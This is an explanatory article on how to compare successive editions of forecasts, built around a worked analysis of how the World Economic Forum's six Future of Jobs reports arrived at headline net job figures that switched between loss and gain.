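# How to Read Successive Editions of a Forecast When the Headline Changes Sign

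## What can change between two editions of a forecast

Many institutions regularly update and republish their forecasts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects economic growth every spring and autumn. The World Economic Forum asks large employers every few years how many jobs they expect to add and cut. Each dated release is an edition (economists say "vintage"). The headline figure is the single number that the publisher or the press uses to sum up an edition.

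Headline figures sometimes change from gain to loss, or from sooner to later, between editions. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs over five years, while *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecast a net gain of 78 million. Employers may have become more optimistic, but the publisher may also have asked different people, counted different workers or looked at different years. Any of these can change the figure even if the outlook stays the same.

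### Fixed targets and rolling targets

If a weather service forecasts Saturday's temperature on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and the number drops from 20 degrees to 14, the forecasters have changed their minds. If the service instead forecasts the temperature 24 hours ahead each day, the number may drop from 20 to 14 simply because the forecasters already expected Saturday to be colder than Friday.

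A forecast's horizon is the time between its publication and the date it is about. The Saturday forecasts form a fixed-target series, whose horizon shrinks with each edition. The 24-hour forecasts form a rolling series, whose target moves forward while the horizon stays at 24 hours. Economists call these "fixed event" and "fixed horizon" forecasts. Yetman (2018), in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, gives as examples a forecast of 2017 inflation that economists repeat every month and a monthly forecast of inflation over the coming 12 months. He argues that when a fixed-event forecast changes, the forecaster's expectation must have changed, because the outcome being forecast is the same.

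A revision is the change, from one edition to the next, in the forecast of the same quantity at the same date. A rolling series, in which each edition forecasts a different date, therefore has no revisions in this sense. *Forking-Sequences* (2025), a paper on forecasting with neural networks, says that where every prediction has its own date, "revisions cannot occur". The World Economic Forum's 2023 report looked ahead to 2027 and its 2025 report to 2030, so the difference between their headline figures is interesting but is not a revision. Revisions also make it possible to test a forecaster's record of changing its forecasts, as Nordhaus (1987) did in *Forecasting Efficiency* for forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices.

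Fixed targets have a drawback too, because forecasters know more about the target in later editions. A forecast of the year's inflation is mostly a guess in January, but by December most of the year's data are in. Yetman therefore warns against comparing measures such as forecaster disagreement across editions. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) deals with this by estimating a separate margin of uncertainty for each forecast horizon.

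Converting one kind of series into the other isn't safe either. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, asks for growth and inflation in the current calendar year and the next, so the horizon changes with every round, as Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan note. A common fix is a weighted average. In October 2012, with three months of the year left, a 12-month forecast would be three twelfths of the forecast for 2012 plus nine twelfths of the forecast for 2013. Yetman checked this shortcut against quarterly forecasts that the same forecasters gave in the same survey round, which add up to a true 12-month figure. Between 1990 and early 2017, the shortcut missed by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on average, about a tenth of the inflation rate. Rounding and inconsistent answers accounted for less than 0.1 points, so most of the gap came from the change of window.

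### Six reasons for a different number

Two editions of a forecast can differ in their target date, reference population, definitions and assumptions, method of calculation, and the people or models that supply the forecast. They can also differ because new information has arrived since the earlier edition, and only this difference reflects something learned about the world.

The reference population is the set of workers, countries or other units to which a forecaster applies rates to get a total. It is easy to confuse with the respondents. For its 2025 jobs report, the World Economic Forum received responses from 1,043 companies with a combined 14.1 million employees. It then multiplied their expected rates of growth and decline by International Labour Organization counts of workers in each occupation, which totalled 1.18 billion employees. The 2023 report used a base of 673 million workers.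 If the same companies had given the same answers in both years, the headline figure would have been about three quarters larger in 2025, assuming the same mix of occupations.

Changes in membership and definition are often tiny, but a careful publisher lists them. The "What's New" section of the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) to its April forecast lists two. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so the IMF now counts it in the totals for the euro area and the advanced economies. The figures for Yemen now cover only the territory that the internationally recognised government controls. Bulgaria's economy is too small to move the euro area's growth rate by much, but the October 2025 and April 2026 figures for "the euro area" cover slightly different groups of countries.

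Some changes of definition have large effects. Nigeria recently moved the base year of its national accounts from 2010 to 2019 and began to count activity that the old accounts had missed, including the digital economy and parts of informal trade. These changes raised the country's measured 2019 output by 40.8 per cent in money terms. If debt is unchanged, that revision lowers the ratio of debt to output by 29 per cent.

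Assumptions are conditions that a forecaster takes as given rather than predicts. In its April 2026 forecast, the IMF assumes that oil will average $82.22 a barrel in 2026, that governments will keep to their established policies, and that the war in Sudan will end by the close of 2026. If the war continues past then, the IMF will have to change its Sudan forecast in a later edition, even if its economists understood the country's economy well.

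The model that produces a forecast can also change between editions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a "nowcast", a running estimate of economic growth in the current quarter that a statistical model updates as data come in. The New York Fed suspended it in September 2021 because the model could not handle the volatile data of the pandemic, and brought it back two years later with a redesigned model.

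The same model defines new information unusually clearly. It predicts each figure before its release, and the bank counts as "news" only the difference between the prediction and the published figure. A bad jobs report that the model fully predicted is not news and does not change the growth estimate. In the first week of July 2023, manufacturing surveys and trade figures were weaker than the model had predicted, and the estimate fell by 0.6 percentage points.

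News alone can change a forecast's sign. When the bank's researchers ran the redesigned model over the data of 2020, the estimate for the third quarter began at an annual rate of −54.1 per cent and rose to +38 per cent once the May employment figures came in. The estimate for that same quarter then reached +51 per cent in early July and dropped back to +27 per cent. Part of that drop came from disappointing retail and industrial data, and part from the scheduled re-estimation of the model's parameters. Re-estimation makes it harder to separate method from news, since the new parameters are themselves based on new data. Nigeria's accounts raise the same difficulty, because the extra output had always existed but someone had to find it.

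### Why net figures change sign so easily

Many headlines are differences between two larger numbers. A budget balance is revenue minus spending, and a net jobs figure is jobs gained minus jobs lost. The separate gains and losses are gross flows, and for jobs the relation is

N = B × (g − l)

where N is the net figure, B the reference population, g the rate of gain and l the rate of loss. Gains and losses added together, as a share of the starting total, give the churn, which measures how much is moving without regard to direction.

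In an invented economy with 1,000 jobs, if employers expect to add 12 per cent and cut 11 per cent, the gains are 120, the losses are 110, and the headline is +10. If they expect to add 11 per cent and cut 12 per cent in the next edition, the headline is −10. Churn, the sum of the two rates, is 23 per cent both times. The forecast changes from growth to decline because each rate has moved by one percentage point, which is well within what a survey might get wrong.

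If every job faces the same rates, changing B changes the size of the headline but not its sign, which depends only on g and l. In real populations the rates differ between occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs can also change the sign. Suppose employers expect care jobs to grow by a net 10 per cent and clerical jobs to shrink by 10 per cent. If one edition covers 550 care jobs and 450 clerical jobs, the total is 55 − 45 = +10. If the next covers 450 care jobs and 550 clerical jobs, the total is 45 − 55 = −10, even though employers' expectations for each occupation are the same.

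American job counts show how large the flows are beside the net. These are measurements and not forecasts, so no disagreement about the future enters into them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) has these figures for private employers, in thousands:

| Three months ending | Gross gains | Gross losses | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7,577 | 7,315 | +262 |
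| June 2025 | 7,598 | 7,893 | −295 |
| September 2025 | 7,518 | 7,633 | −115 |
| December 2025 | 7,859 | 7,250 | +609 |
| March 2026 | 7,381 | 7,293 | +88 |

The net figure changed sign twice in a year. Between March and June 2025 gross gains barely changed but gross losses rose by 8 per cent, which turned a net gain of 262,000 into a net loss of 295,000. Gains and losses together stayed between 11.0 and 11.7 per cent of employment throughout. These counts are also revised. The October 2026 release that contains them revised five years of seasonally adjusted data.

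### Bridges, and why the order matters

A bridge is an account that splits the difference between two editions into its causes. The idea is old in demography. Paglino recounts in *Estimating group-specific contributions to differences between demographic measures* that Kitagawa showed in 1955 how to divide the gap between two populations' death rates into a part due to different death rates at each age and a part due to one population being older. The same method fits a jobs forecast, with occupations in place of ages.

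When causes multiply, as B and the rates do, it is harder for a bridge to separate their effects. In the invented economy, the first edition covers 1,000 jobs, with 11 per cent gained and 12 per cent lost, so the headline is −10. For the second edition, the publisher widens the coverage to 2,000 jobs, and employers now expect to gain 12 per cent and lose 11 per cent, so the headline is +20. How much of the 30-job difference is due to the employers' new answers?

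If the rates change first, the headline rises from −10 to +10, and widening the coverage then raises it to +20. If the coverage changes first, the headline falls from −10 to −20, and the new rates then raise it to +20.

| Order of changes | Due to new rates | Due to wider coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates, then coverage | +20 | +10 | +30 |
| Coverage, then rates | +40 | −10 | +30 |
| Average of both orders | +30 | 0 | +30 |

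Both orders are arithmetically correct, but they give opposite signs for the effect of the wider coverage on the headline. Someone could therefore choose the order that plays the employers' change of mind up or down.

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values, a method from game theory that treats each cause as a player and averages its contribution over every order in which the players could join. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method because its shares always add up to the total and do not depend on the order chosen. When the causes merely add, every order gives the same answer. The paper also warns that reading the contributions as proportions can mislead if the outcome can be negative, as it can here. In the example, with the coverage changed first, the new rates account for 133 per cent of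 the swing. It is better to state a bridge in the forecast's own units, such as jobs, dollars or centimetres.

Averaging is still a convention for dividing the part of the change that the causes produce together, and it doesn't show how much of that part is really due to each. It is also laborious. Two causes require four versions of the forecast, the two published ones and two hybrids, and six causes require 64, most of which only the publisher would have the data to compute.

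Some publishers itemise the changes to their forecasts. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* for 5 April 2019 listed the week's changes to its estimate of first-quarter growth. The model's forecast was that employers would add 61,500 jobs in March, but the official count was 196,000, and that difference added 0.023 percentage points to the growth estimate. Revisions to data already published added 0.064, nearly three times as much, and revisions to the model's parameters added 0.004. A reader who saw only the headline might well have attributed the change to the jobs report.

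Seven forecasts illustrate these ideas. The World Economic Forum's jobs reports have a reference population that keeps changing. United States budget projections assume that current law continues. Growth forecasts cover the same year often enough that their revisions can be tested. Projections of Antarctica's effect on sea level are net figures, in which snowfall counts against ice loss. Energy projections depend heavily on assumptions about policy. In surveys of when AI will match human workers, the wording and the respondents matter as much as the date. When researchers estimate AI's effect on programmers' speed, the tools can change faster than anyone can measure them.

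## How the World Economic Forum's six jobs reports produced their headline numbers

The World Economic Forum has published six editions of its jobs report since January 2016, each covering the next four or five years. The forecast net change in jobs has switched between gain and loss three times. The table gives jobs in millions.

| Published | Period | Jobs gained | Jobs lost | Net | Economies |
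|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 2015–2020 | 2 | 7.1 | −5.1 | 15 |
| September 2018 | 2018–2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 | 20 |
| October 2020 | 2020–2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 | 26 |
| April 2023 | 2023–2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 | 45 |
| January 2025 | 2025–2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 55 |
| December 2026 | 2027–2032 | 217 | 128 | +89 | 55 |

The newest edition, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), came out in December 2026. No two editions forecast to the same year, so none of the changes in the headline number is a revision of an earlier forecast.

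Between the first two editions, projected job gains rose from 2 million to 133 million, and projected losses rose from 7.1 million to 75 million. Employers who become more hopeful should plan to create more jobs and cut fewer, so a change of mood over less than three years can't explain both increases. Most of the jump must come from how the Forum counted. The method appendix to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) confirms that the Forum adjusted its approach after the first survey. Among other things, the 2018 survey asked employers to estimate the present and future composition of their workforce.

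The Forum has also changed which jobs belong in the totals. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), the 85 million lost jobs are those that a new division of labour between people and machines may displace, and the 97 million gained are roles better suited to that division. The 2026 totals cover the effects of five broad "macrotrends": technology, geopolitics, the economy, demographic change, and climate and energy. Only 24 per cent of employers named growing working-age populations as a key trend, but the 2026 edition attributes its largest net gain to it, 11.2 million jobs that the 2020 definition would exclude.

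### Who answers the survey

Chief executives and heads of personnel, strategy or training answer the survey on behalf of large companies. The World Economic Forum distributes it through its own network and through regional partners, such as the Confederation of Indian Industry and Waseda University in Japan, so the companies are not a random sample. It tells the partners what kind of company to approach. In 2018 it asked them to include firms from each country's 100 largest by staff or revenue, and for the 2025 edition it set a threshold of 500 employees.

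The number of employers surveyed fell from 371 in 2016 to 313 in 2018, then rose to 803 in 2023, 1,043 in 2025 and more than 1,500 in 2026. The companies in the 2025 and 2026 surveys were much smaller on average than those in 2018. The 2018 respondents employed more than 15 million people, or about 48,000 each. The 2025 respondents employed 14.1 million, or about 13,500 each, and the 2026 respondents employed 24 million, or about 16,000 each.

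Company size matters because the Forum seems to give a small respondent as much weight as a large one. Its 2025 appendix describes averages weighted by the number of respondents and by shares of each company's workforce, not by total headcount. If smaller companies expect to grow faster than giant ones, adding smaller companies raises the forecast even if no employer has changed its plans. The published totals are not enough to tell whether smaller companies do expect faster growth.

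The surveys also came to cover a wider mix of industries, with 12 groups in 2018, 15 in 2020, 22 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. The 2018 survey had no separate group for agriculture, education or government, and the 2025 survey had all three. When the Forum announced its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), it listed farmworkers and educators among the roles it expected to grow. Some of the job growth forecast in later editions may therefore come from parts of the economy that the earlier surveys covered poorly or not at all.

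A company may associate itself with up to ten economies and three industries, so one multinational's response can help to shape ten national profiles. More than half of the 2025 respondents operate in more than one economy.

### From a list of roles to a rate

For the 2025 edition, each employer sorted roles from the Forum's list into four groups: main roles it expected to grow, main roles it expected to shrink, main roles it expected to stay stable, and roles that are small today but strategically important and growing. Each group could hold up to five roles, so the form had room for ten growing roles but only five declining ones. The employer then estimated each group's share of its workforce and how much the growing and declining groups would change in size by 2030. The Forum set the growth of stable roles at zero.

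It then combined the answers into one rate for each role. In an invented example, 100 employers list nurses, and the group containing them makes up the same fraction of the workforce at each employer. Sixty employers expect growth of 15 per cent, thirty expect no change and ten expect a fall of 10 per cent. The gains come to 60 × 15 = 900 and the losses to 10 × 10 = 100, so the net rate is (900 − 100) / 100 = 8 per cent. Churn is (900 + 100) / 100 = 10 per cent.

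In an average like this, a minority of employers who expect large changes can outweigh a majority who expect small ones. In 2023, more employers expected the number of construction workers to fall than to rise, but the World Economic Forum forecast a million additional construction workers because the employers who expected growth expected larger changes.

According to the World Economic Forum's 2023 method appendix, employers surveyed that year gave the current fraction of their workforce in each group and the fraction they predicted for 2027. In 2025, employers instead gave the current fraction and a rate of growth or decline. The two questions can produce quite different answers for the same company, even though they sound almost the same.

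Take an invented company with 1,000 staff that expects to grow quickly:

| Group of roles | Staff now | Staff in five years | Share now | Share in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 300 | 600 | 30% | 48% |
| Stable | 500 | 500 | 50% | 40% |
| Declining | 200 | 150 | 20% | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,250 | 100% | 100% |

In answer to the 2025 question, the company reports that its growing roles will double and its declining roles will shrink by a quarter. It therefore expects to gain 300 jobs and lose 50, which makes its workforce 25 per cent larger. In answer to the 2023 question, it reports that growing roles will gain 18 percentage points of the workforce, while declining roles will lose 8 and stable roles will lose 10, even though the number of stable jobs doesn't change. The changes in share must add up to zero, because shares add up to 100 per cent however large the company becomes.

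If employers in 2023 gave shares that added up in this way, their answers did not show whether their workforces would grow overall. The Forum could still get a worldwide total other than zero, because it calculated a rate for each role and multiplied it by the number of people in that role. But the sign of that total depended on which occupations had many workers, not on whether companies expected to expand. From 2025 employers could report overall growth directly, so the change of question alone could raise the net figure if most companies expected to grow, or lower it if most expected to shrink.

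The 2020 edition shows how a net loss in workforce shares can become a net gain in jobs. Employers expected increasingly redundant roles to fall from 15.4 to 9 per cent of their workforce, a drop of 6.4 percentage points, and emerging roles to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 per cent, a gain of 5.7 points. The World Economic Forum estimated that 85 million jobs would be displaced and 97 million created, a net gain of 12 million.

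The 2020 report's two job totals imply different workforce sizes. If 97 million new jobs are 5.7 per cent of the workforce, it has about 1.7 billion workers, but if 85 million lost jobs are 6.4 per cent, it has about 1.3 billion. Applied to the same workforce, the two percentages give a net loss. The Forum may have weighted the occupations differently, or assumed that workforces would grow overall. Its chapter on these forecasts gives neither a base population nor the intermediate steps, so an outsider can't use it to reproduce the net gain reported in 2020.

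### From rates to millions of jobs

Because the Forum multiplies these rates by worker counts from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, large occupations dominate the total. In the 2023 edition, employers expected the number of AI and machine learning specialists to rise by 40 per cent, which came to 1 million jobs, and the number of assembly and factory workers to fall by only 5 per cent, which came to about 2 million.

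Office and checkout work had a much larger effect. Employers expected demand for cashiers, data-entry clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries to fall by 25 to 35 per cent, which the Forum estimated would mean 26 million fewer jobs. The whole forecast was a net loss of 14 million, so if employers had expected half as large a fall in demand for these roles, the headline would have been close to zero.

The Forum uses ILO figures for broad occupational categories, but its own list contains many narrower jobs. To match the two, it extended a US Bureau of Labor Statistics table that links the American and international classification systems. The number of workers in any one role is therefore an approximation, even before the Forum applies a rate to it.

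The reference population has changed the most. For 2023 the Forum counted only countries with ILO data, which gave 820 million workers, and it had enough survey answers to cover 673 million of them. For 2025 the ILO data covered 2.18 billion employees. China is missing from the ILO's figures by occupation, so the Forum assumed that it has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world and scaled every count up in line with China's share of global employment. That brought the total to 2.76 billion, of which the survey covered 1.18 billion.

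The adjustment for China explains about half of the increase. It multiplied the data by 2.76 / 2.18, or about 1.27. Without it, the 2025 base would have been roughly 930 million, still more than a third larger than in 2023. The adjustment also assumes that China's mix of jobs matches the average, which is a strong assumption because China employs a large share of the world's factory workers. If Chinese employment has more manufacturing and fewer office jobs than the average, the adjustment gives too much weight to employers' expectations for office jobs.

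The 2023 appendix cites an ILO estimate of 1.739 billion employees worldwide, including countries without detailed data. Two years later, the World Economic Forum's dataset covered 2.76 billion employees. The number of employees did not grow by a billion in two years, so the two figures must count different things. The later data may include some self-employed people, but the Forum gives no explanation in the 2025 appendix.

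The base for the December 2026 edition was probably about 1.5 billion jobs, more than twice the 2023 base. The Forum describes the net gain of 89 million as 6 per cent of today's total employment, which, allowing for rounding, means a base of between 1.4 and 1.6 billion. An article on the Indian results, Makhana Mornings' *What the WEF's 28% India job churn estimate actually means* (2026), gives global churn as 23 per cent. Gains and losses total 345 million, which is 23 per cent of 1.5 billion. As a check, the same division gives 1.19 billion for 2025 and about 660 million for 2023, both close to the bases that the Forum published.

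"Total employment" is also a misleading name for this base. In 2023 the Forum put the number of people in formal or informal work worldwide at 3.3 billion. The 89 million jobs are 6 per cent of the employment the survey can represent, but less than 3 per cent of 3.3 billion.

### What the Forum leaves out, and what it admits

The Forum's 2018 report excluded small and medium-sized firms and the informal sector, meaning work without a formal contract or registration. The 2025 report excluded small enterprises and informal work, and Makhana Mornings reports the same exclusions for 2026. These exclusions matter most in poorer countries, where many people work on family farms, in street trade or in tiny workshops. A company with 500 staff can describe its own plans well but knows little about these workers.

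The World Economic Forum was most open about the uncertainty of its net figure in the 2023 edition. It wrote that the figure is "subject to a high degree of uncertainty as it is not holistic", but in the same sentence described the result as "a contraction of global labour markets". It also said that readers should not treat the results as comprehensive. The calculation covered 673 million workers, about a fifth of the world's workers. The Forum explained that it left out the other 147 million workers in its data because it could not survey enough companies in the sectors that employ them.

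The 2023 edition also urged caution about its forecast of 3 million extra teaching jobs, because few education employers had answered the survey. It gave a similar warning about its forecast that the number of agricultural professionals, especially equipment operators, would rise by 30 per cent, or 3 million jobs. Many farm workers have employers of a kind that rarely answers the survey. This problem still matters in the 2026 edition, where agricultural workers lead the job gains with 12 million. It is important to check that edition's detailed tables to see whether the newer sample covers farming well enough to support that number.

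In 2025 the Forum said that it lacked enough data to estimate growth for roles employing 1.58 billion people, more than half of its adjusted dataset. This gap is separate from the exclusion of informal work. Some of these people may have ordinary jobs at large companies, but too few respondents named their roles among the handful that each could list. The headline total of +78 million omits these roles, so reading it as a figure for the world in effect assumes no net change in the number of these jobs.

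### How the news reported the numbers

Most of the news coverage linked the numbers to AI. In September 2024, Allwork.Space (2024) repeated the 2023 edition's forecast of 69 million new and 83 million displaced jobs in an article on a newer Forum paper, and described AI and automation as the main causes of change. But employers in the 2023 edition expected a global economic slowdown to displace the most jobs, followed by supply shortages and rising costs.

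The headline turned positive in 2025, but news coverage still attributed the numbers to AI. eWeek's *170 Million New Jobs, 92 Million Lost* presented the 92 million displaced jobs as evidence of AI's disruption. A reposted news article, Kowatek's *AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030*, criticised CNN for leading with the 40 per cent of employers who planned to cut staff where AI could automate tasks, then credited AI with all 170 million new jobs. The Forum had attributed both totals to macrotrends as a whole, not to AI alone. Its own press release added to the confusion, because the title referred to "78 Million New Job Opportunities" when 78 million was the net figure and the number of new jobs was 170 million.

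These stories show that a reader could take either a gloomy or a cheerful headline from the same edition. The 40 per cent is a share of employers, and it can't be compared with a net number of jobs because an employer planning to cut ten people counts as much towards it as one planning to cut ten thousand.

For the December 2026 edition, the Forum did publish AI's separate contribution of about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced, for a net effect of +0.4 million. The German news agency dpa-AFX nevertheless attributed the whole net gain of 89 million to the upheaval AI is causing at work. Euronews' *World Economic Forum projects 89 million more jobs by 2032* (2026) correctly reported that large employers expect the gain and that AI's net effect is close to zero. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) called the same +0.4 million "moderately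 positive". Its headline came from a separate Forum finding that 14 of every 100 workers will need training and are unlikely to get it, up from 11 in the previous edition.

The Forum expects churn of 28 per cent in India by 2032. Makhana Mornings spent most of its article explaining that this does not mean 28 per cent of jobs will disappear, since churn also counts jobs that employers create.

In *Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032*, Kitson (2026) also reported a smaller change of sign, writing that automation and robotics, "previously seen as threats", should now generate almost 2 million jobs. Kitson presented this as a change in expectations and did not mention that the Forum had surveyed a larger group of employers about a later period. The headline referred to growth in the whole global labour market, but the article applied the 6 per cent growth rate to "the sectors analysed".

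## The six jobs forecasts compared on one scale

The World Economic Forum applies employers' expectations to a different number of workers in each edition, so its totals in millions of jobs are hard to compare. For four of the six editions, the table divides each total by the number of workers it is based on, which gives comparable rates. It also shows the number of jobs gained for every 100 lost, which can be calculated without the number of workers and so covers 2016 and 2020 as well.

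| Published | Workers covered | Gained | Lost | Net | Churn | Gained per 100 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | – | – | – | 28 |
| 2018 | about 1,150m | 11.6% | 6.5% | +5.1% | 18.1% | 177 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | – | 114 |
| 2023 | 673m | 10.3% | 12.3% | −2.1% | 22.6% | 83 |
| 2025 | 1,180m | 14.4% | 7.8% | +6.6% | 22.2% | 185 |
| 2026 | about 1,500m | 14.5% | 8.5% | +5.9% | 23.0% | 170 |

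Between 2023 and 2025 the net figure went from −2.1 to +6.6 per cent because employers expected a much larger share of churn to be new jobs. Churn itself barely moved. The 2018 forecast covered four years and the later ones five, so churn looks even steadier per year, at between 4.4 and 4.6 per cent in all four rows.

The questionnaire may explain some of this steadiness. The Forum asks each company to name both growing and declining roles, so even a company with modest plans will probably name some of each.

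The headline gain rose from 78 million jobs in the last edition to 89 million in the newest, but the net rate fell from 6.6 to 5.9 per cent. At the 2025 rates, a base of 1.5 billion workers would have produced a gain of about 99 million.

### The 92 million jobs between 2023 and 2025

The headline rose by 92 million jobs between the 2023 and 2025 editions, from −14 million to +78 million. Both the employers' rates and the reference population had changed. Applying the 2023 rates to the 2025 population gives a loss of about 25 million jobs, and applying the 2025 rates to the 2023 population gives a gain of about 44 million. The share of the rise due to each change depends on which one is applied first, so the last row of the table averages the two orders.

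| Order of changes | Due to new rates | Due to larger population | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, then rates | +103m | −11m | +92m |
| Rates, then population | +58m | +34m | +92m |
| Average of both orders | +81m | +11m | +92m |

On average, new rates account for about 81 million of the swing and the larger population for about 11 million. The new rates alone caused the change of sign, but a different mix of jobs can change the average rate even if no employer changes its mind.

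Farm work is the clearest example. The World Economic Forum's 2025 edition forecast 35 million more farmworkers by 2030, or 45 per cent of the whole net gain, in an occupation that employs more than 200 million people. The 2023 edition forecast only 3 million more agricultural jobs, a rise of 30 per cent, so the roles it covered employed about 10 million people. Farm work therefore seems to account for well over a third of the growth in the reference population between the two editions.

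The survey leaves out small and informal employers, and so most of the world's farms. The Forum then extrapolates to more than 200 million people from the answers of the few large agricultural employers and other companies that list farm roles.

| Published | Net jobs | Of which farm work | Net without farm work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −14m | +3m | −17m |
| 2025 | +78m | +35m | +43m |
| 2026 | +89m | +12m | +77m |

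Without farm work, the 2025 forecast is still a gain, of about 4.4 per cent of the remaining workers, and the swing from 2023 shrinks from 92 million to 60 million jobs. Between the two latest editions, the forecast for farm work fell by 23 million jobs and the forecast for everything else rose by 34 million. These figures are rough because the names and boundaries of the farm roles differ a little between editions.

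An outsider can't split the rest of the 81 million between new respondents and the mix of roles. Isolating the effect of new respondents would require the answers of companies that took part both times, but the Forum publishes only averages. Isolating the mix of roles would require matching lists with a rate and a worker count for each role, but the lists don't match. Legal secretaries, for example, were just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs in 2025 and did not appear in the 2023 list.

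The change of question, from workforce shares in 2023 to growth rates in 2025, is the hardest to adjust for, because converting one kind of answer into the other requires knowing how fast each company expected to grow.

Employers' expectations probably did change as well. In 2023 they expected a global economic slowdown to displace more jobs than anything else. In 2025, according to the World Economic Forum, they expected slower growth to reduce jobs by only 1.6 million on balance. They became gloomier about some occupations even as the headline improved. Graphic designers were a moderately growing job in 2023, but two years later they were among the fastest-declining, alongside legal secretaries. The World Economic Forum suggests this may be because generative AI is increasingly able to do knowledge work. Like-for-like comparisons of single occupations are the reports' best evidence that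 employers changed their minds, but they can't be added up to 81 million.

### Why workforce shares cannot settle the sign

In 2018, the World Economic Forum reported that the companies it surveyed, which had just over 15 million workers, expected to gain 1.74 million jobs and lose 0.98 million, a net gain of 0.76 million. For its headline, the Forum extrapolated both figures to all workers at large firms outside agriculture. This multiplied each by about 76, giving 133 million jobs gained and 75 million lost, a net gain of 58 million.

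The multiplication can't have changed the sign, but it assumes that each surveyed worker resembles 75 others at companies that did not answer. The Forum presented the result as "one set of estimates" from a range and advised caution.

The same companies also expected growing professions to rise from 16 to 27 per cent of their staff and declining roles to fall from 31 to 21 per cent. If their total headcount had stayed at 15 million, these changes would add 1.65 million jobs and remove 1.5 million, a net gain of 0.15 million, which is a fifth of the Forum's count. Expected growth in total headcount could explain some of the difference, since it would raise the gains and reduce the losses. It can't explain all of it, because the published gains fit a final workforce of about 15.3 million and the published losses fit one of about 17.5 million. Perhaps the shares are averages that count each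 company equally, while the job counts add up workers.

The 2020 edition is a harder case because its shares imply a loss but its headline is a gain. Both can be true if the companies' total workforce grows. In the World Economic Forum's figures, emerging roles rise from 7.8 to 13.5 per cent of the workforce and declining roles fall from 15.4 to 9 per cent. If the workforce grows by a factor y, then for every 100 workers today, emerging roles gain 13.5y − 7.8 jobs and declining roles lose 15.4 − 9y.

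| Growth of total workforce by 2025 | Emerging roles | Declining roles | Net of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.7 | −6.4 | −0.7 |
| 3.1% | +6.1 | −6.1 | 0 |
| 6.7% | +6.6 | −5.8 | +0.8 |

The same answers about shares can therefore accompany a loss, no change or a gain. Even in the first row, total employment doesn't fall, because the missing 0.7 jobs have moved into roles that are neither emerging nor declining.

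Employment growth of 6.7 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent a year, reproduces the headline's ratio of 97 million new jobs to 85 million displaced and implies a base of roughly 1.47 billion workers. If the Forum assumed something like this, its headline left out almost 90 million extra jobs in the roles between the two groups, many times the reported net gain of 12 million.

The headline can be a net gain in jobs even when more companies expect to cut staff than to add them, as in 2018 and 2020. In 2018 nearly half of the companies expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce, and 38 per cent expected to extend it. In 2020, 43 per cent expected to cut and 34 per cent expected to expand.

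### How much of the forecast is about AI

The Forum's December 2026 estimate for AI has a close equivalent in its 2025 edition, which gave separate numbers for trends in "AI and information processing technology".

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI creates | 11m | 19m |
| Jobs AI displaces | 9m | 18m |
| Net effect of AI | +2m | +0.4m |
| AI's share of all gains and losses | 8% | 11% |

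The amount of change that employers attribute to AI nearly doubled, while the net effect shrank towards zero. Since the 2026 figure is the difference between two numbers of almost 20 million, an error of 3 per cent in either could reverse its sign. The World Economic Forum calls the net change comparatively small. It is less than half a per cent of the 89 million headline, whereas climate and energy trends account for 10.1 million.

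Employment in particular occupations can change a lot even when the net effect is near zero. Gibson reports that employers expect 22 per cent fewer web developers and 16 per cent fewer software testers by 2032.

The Forum's forecast changed more for robotics than for AI. In 2025 it expected robots and autonomous systems to cause a net loss of 5 million jobs, the largest for any technology. In 2026, as Kitson reported, it expected a net gain of almost 2 million. It expected demography to affect jobs much more than either technology.

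The World Economic Forum's 2025 figures for individual trends also don't add up to its headline of 78 million jobs. The net effects it gave total about 33 million, or about 40 million with a reasonable allowance for the trends without a number. The Forum explains that some large occupations, such as delivery drivers and building trades, are growing because of many trends at once, so it may not have assigned those jobs to any single trend. The 2025 appendix describes how the Forum converted employers' rates into numbers of jobs, but not how it divided those jobs among trends. A different way of dividing them could plausibly make AI's net contribution several million higher or lower.

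### Did the expired forecasts come true?

The forecasts to 2020, 2022 and 2025 have all passed their target dates, but it is surprisingly hard to say whether they were right.

The 2016 edition forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs by 2020. Global unemployment did peak that year, at 6.6 per cent, as FM magazine's *The future of jobs* notes, but the cause was a pandemic that the employers surveyed in 2015 had not anticipated. The 2020 edition forecast a net gain, starting from a year when employment was unusually low. By the time of the 2025 report, unemployment had fallen to 4.9 per cent, the lowest since 1991, so almost any forecast of growth from 2020 would look good on this evidence. The pandemic fell in the middle of the 2018 edition's forecast period, which ran to 2022.

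The unemployment rate is a poor substitute for a count of jobs, because people who stop looking for work drop out of it. Counts are also hard to compare over time. According to Human Resources Online's *Behind the numbers* (2026), the International Labour Organization projects 186 million unemployed people in 2026, or 4.9 per cent, which implies about 3.6 billion people in work. In 2023 the Forum cited an estimate of 3.3 billion. An increase of 300 million in three years would be far larger than any net figure the Forum has published, but the statisticians may have revised their methods between the two estimates. Checking the forecasts against these counts therefore has the same weakness as comparing the forecasts with each other, since the counts also come in successive editions.

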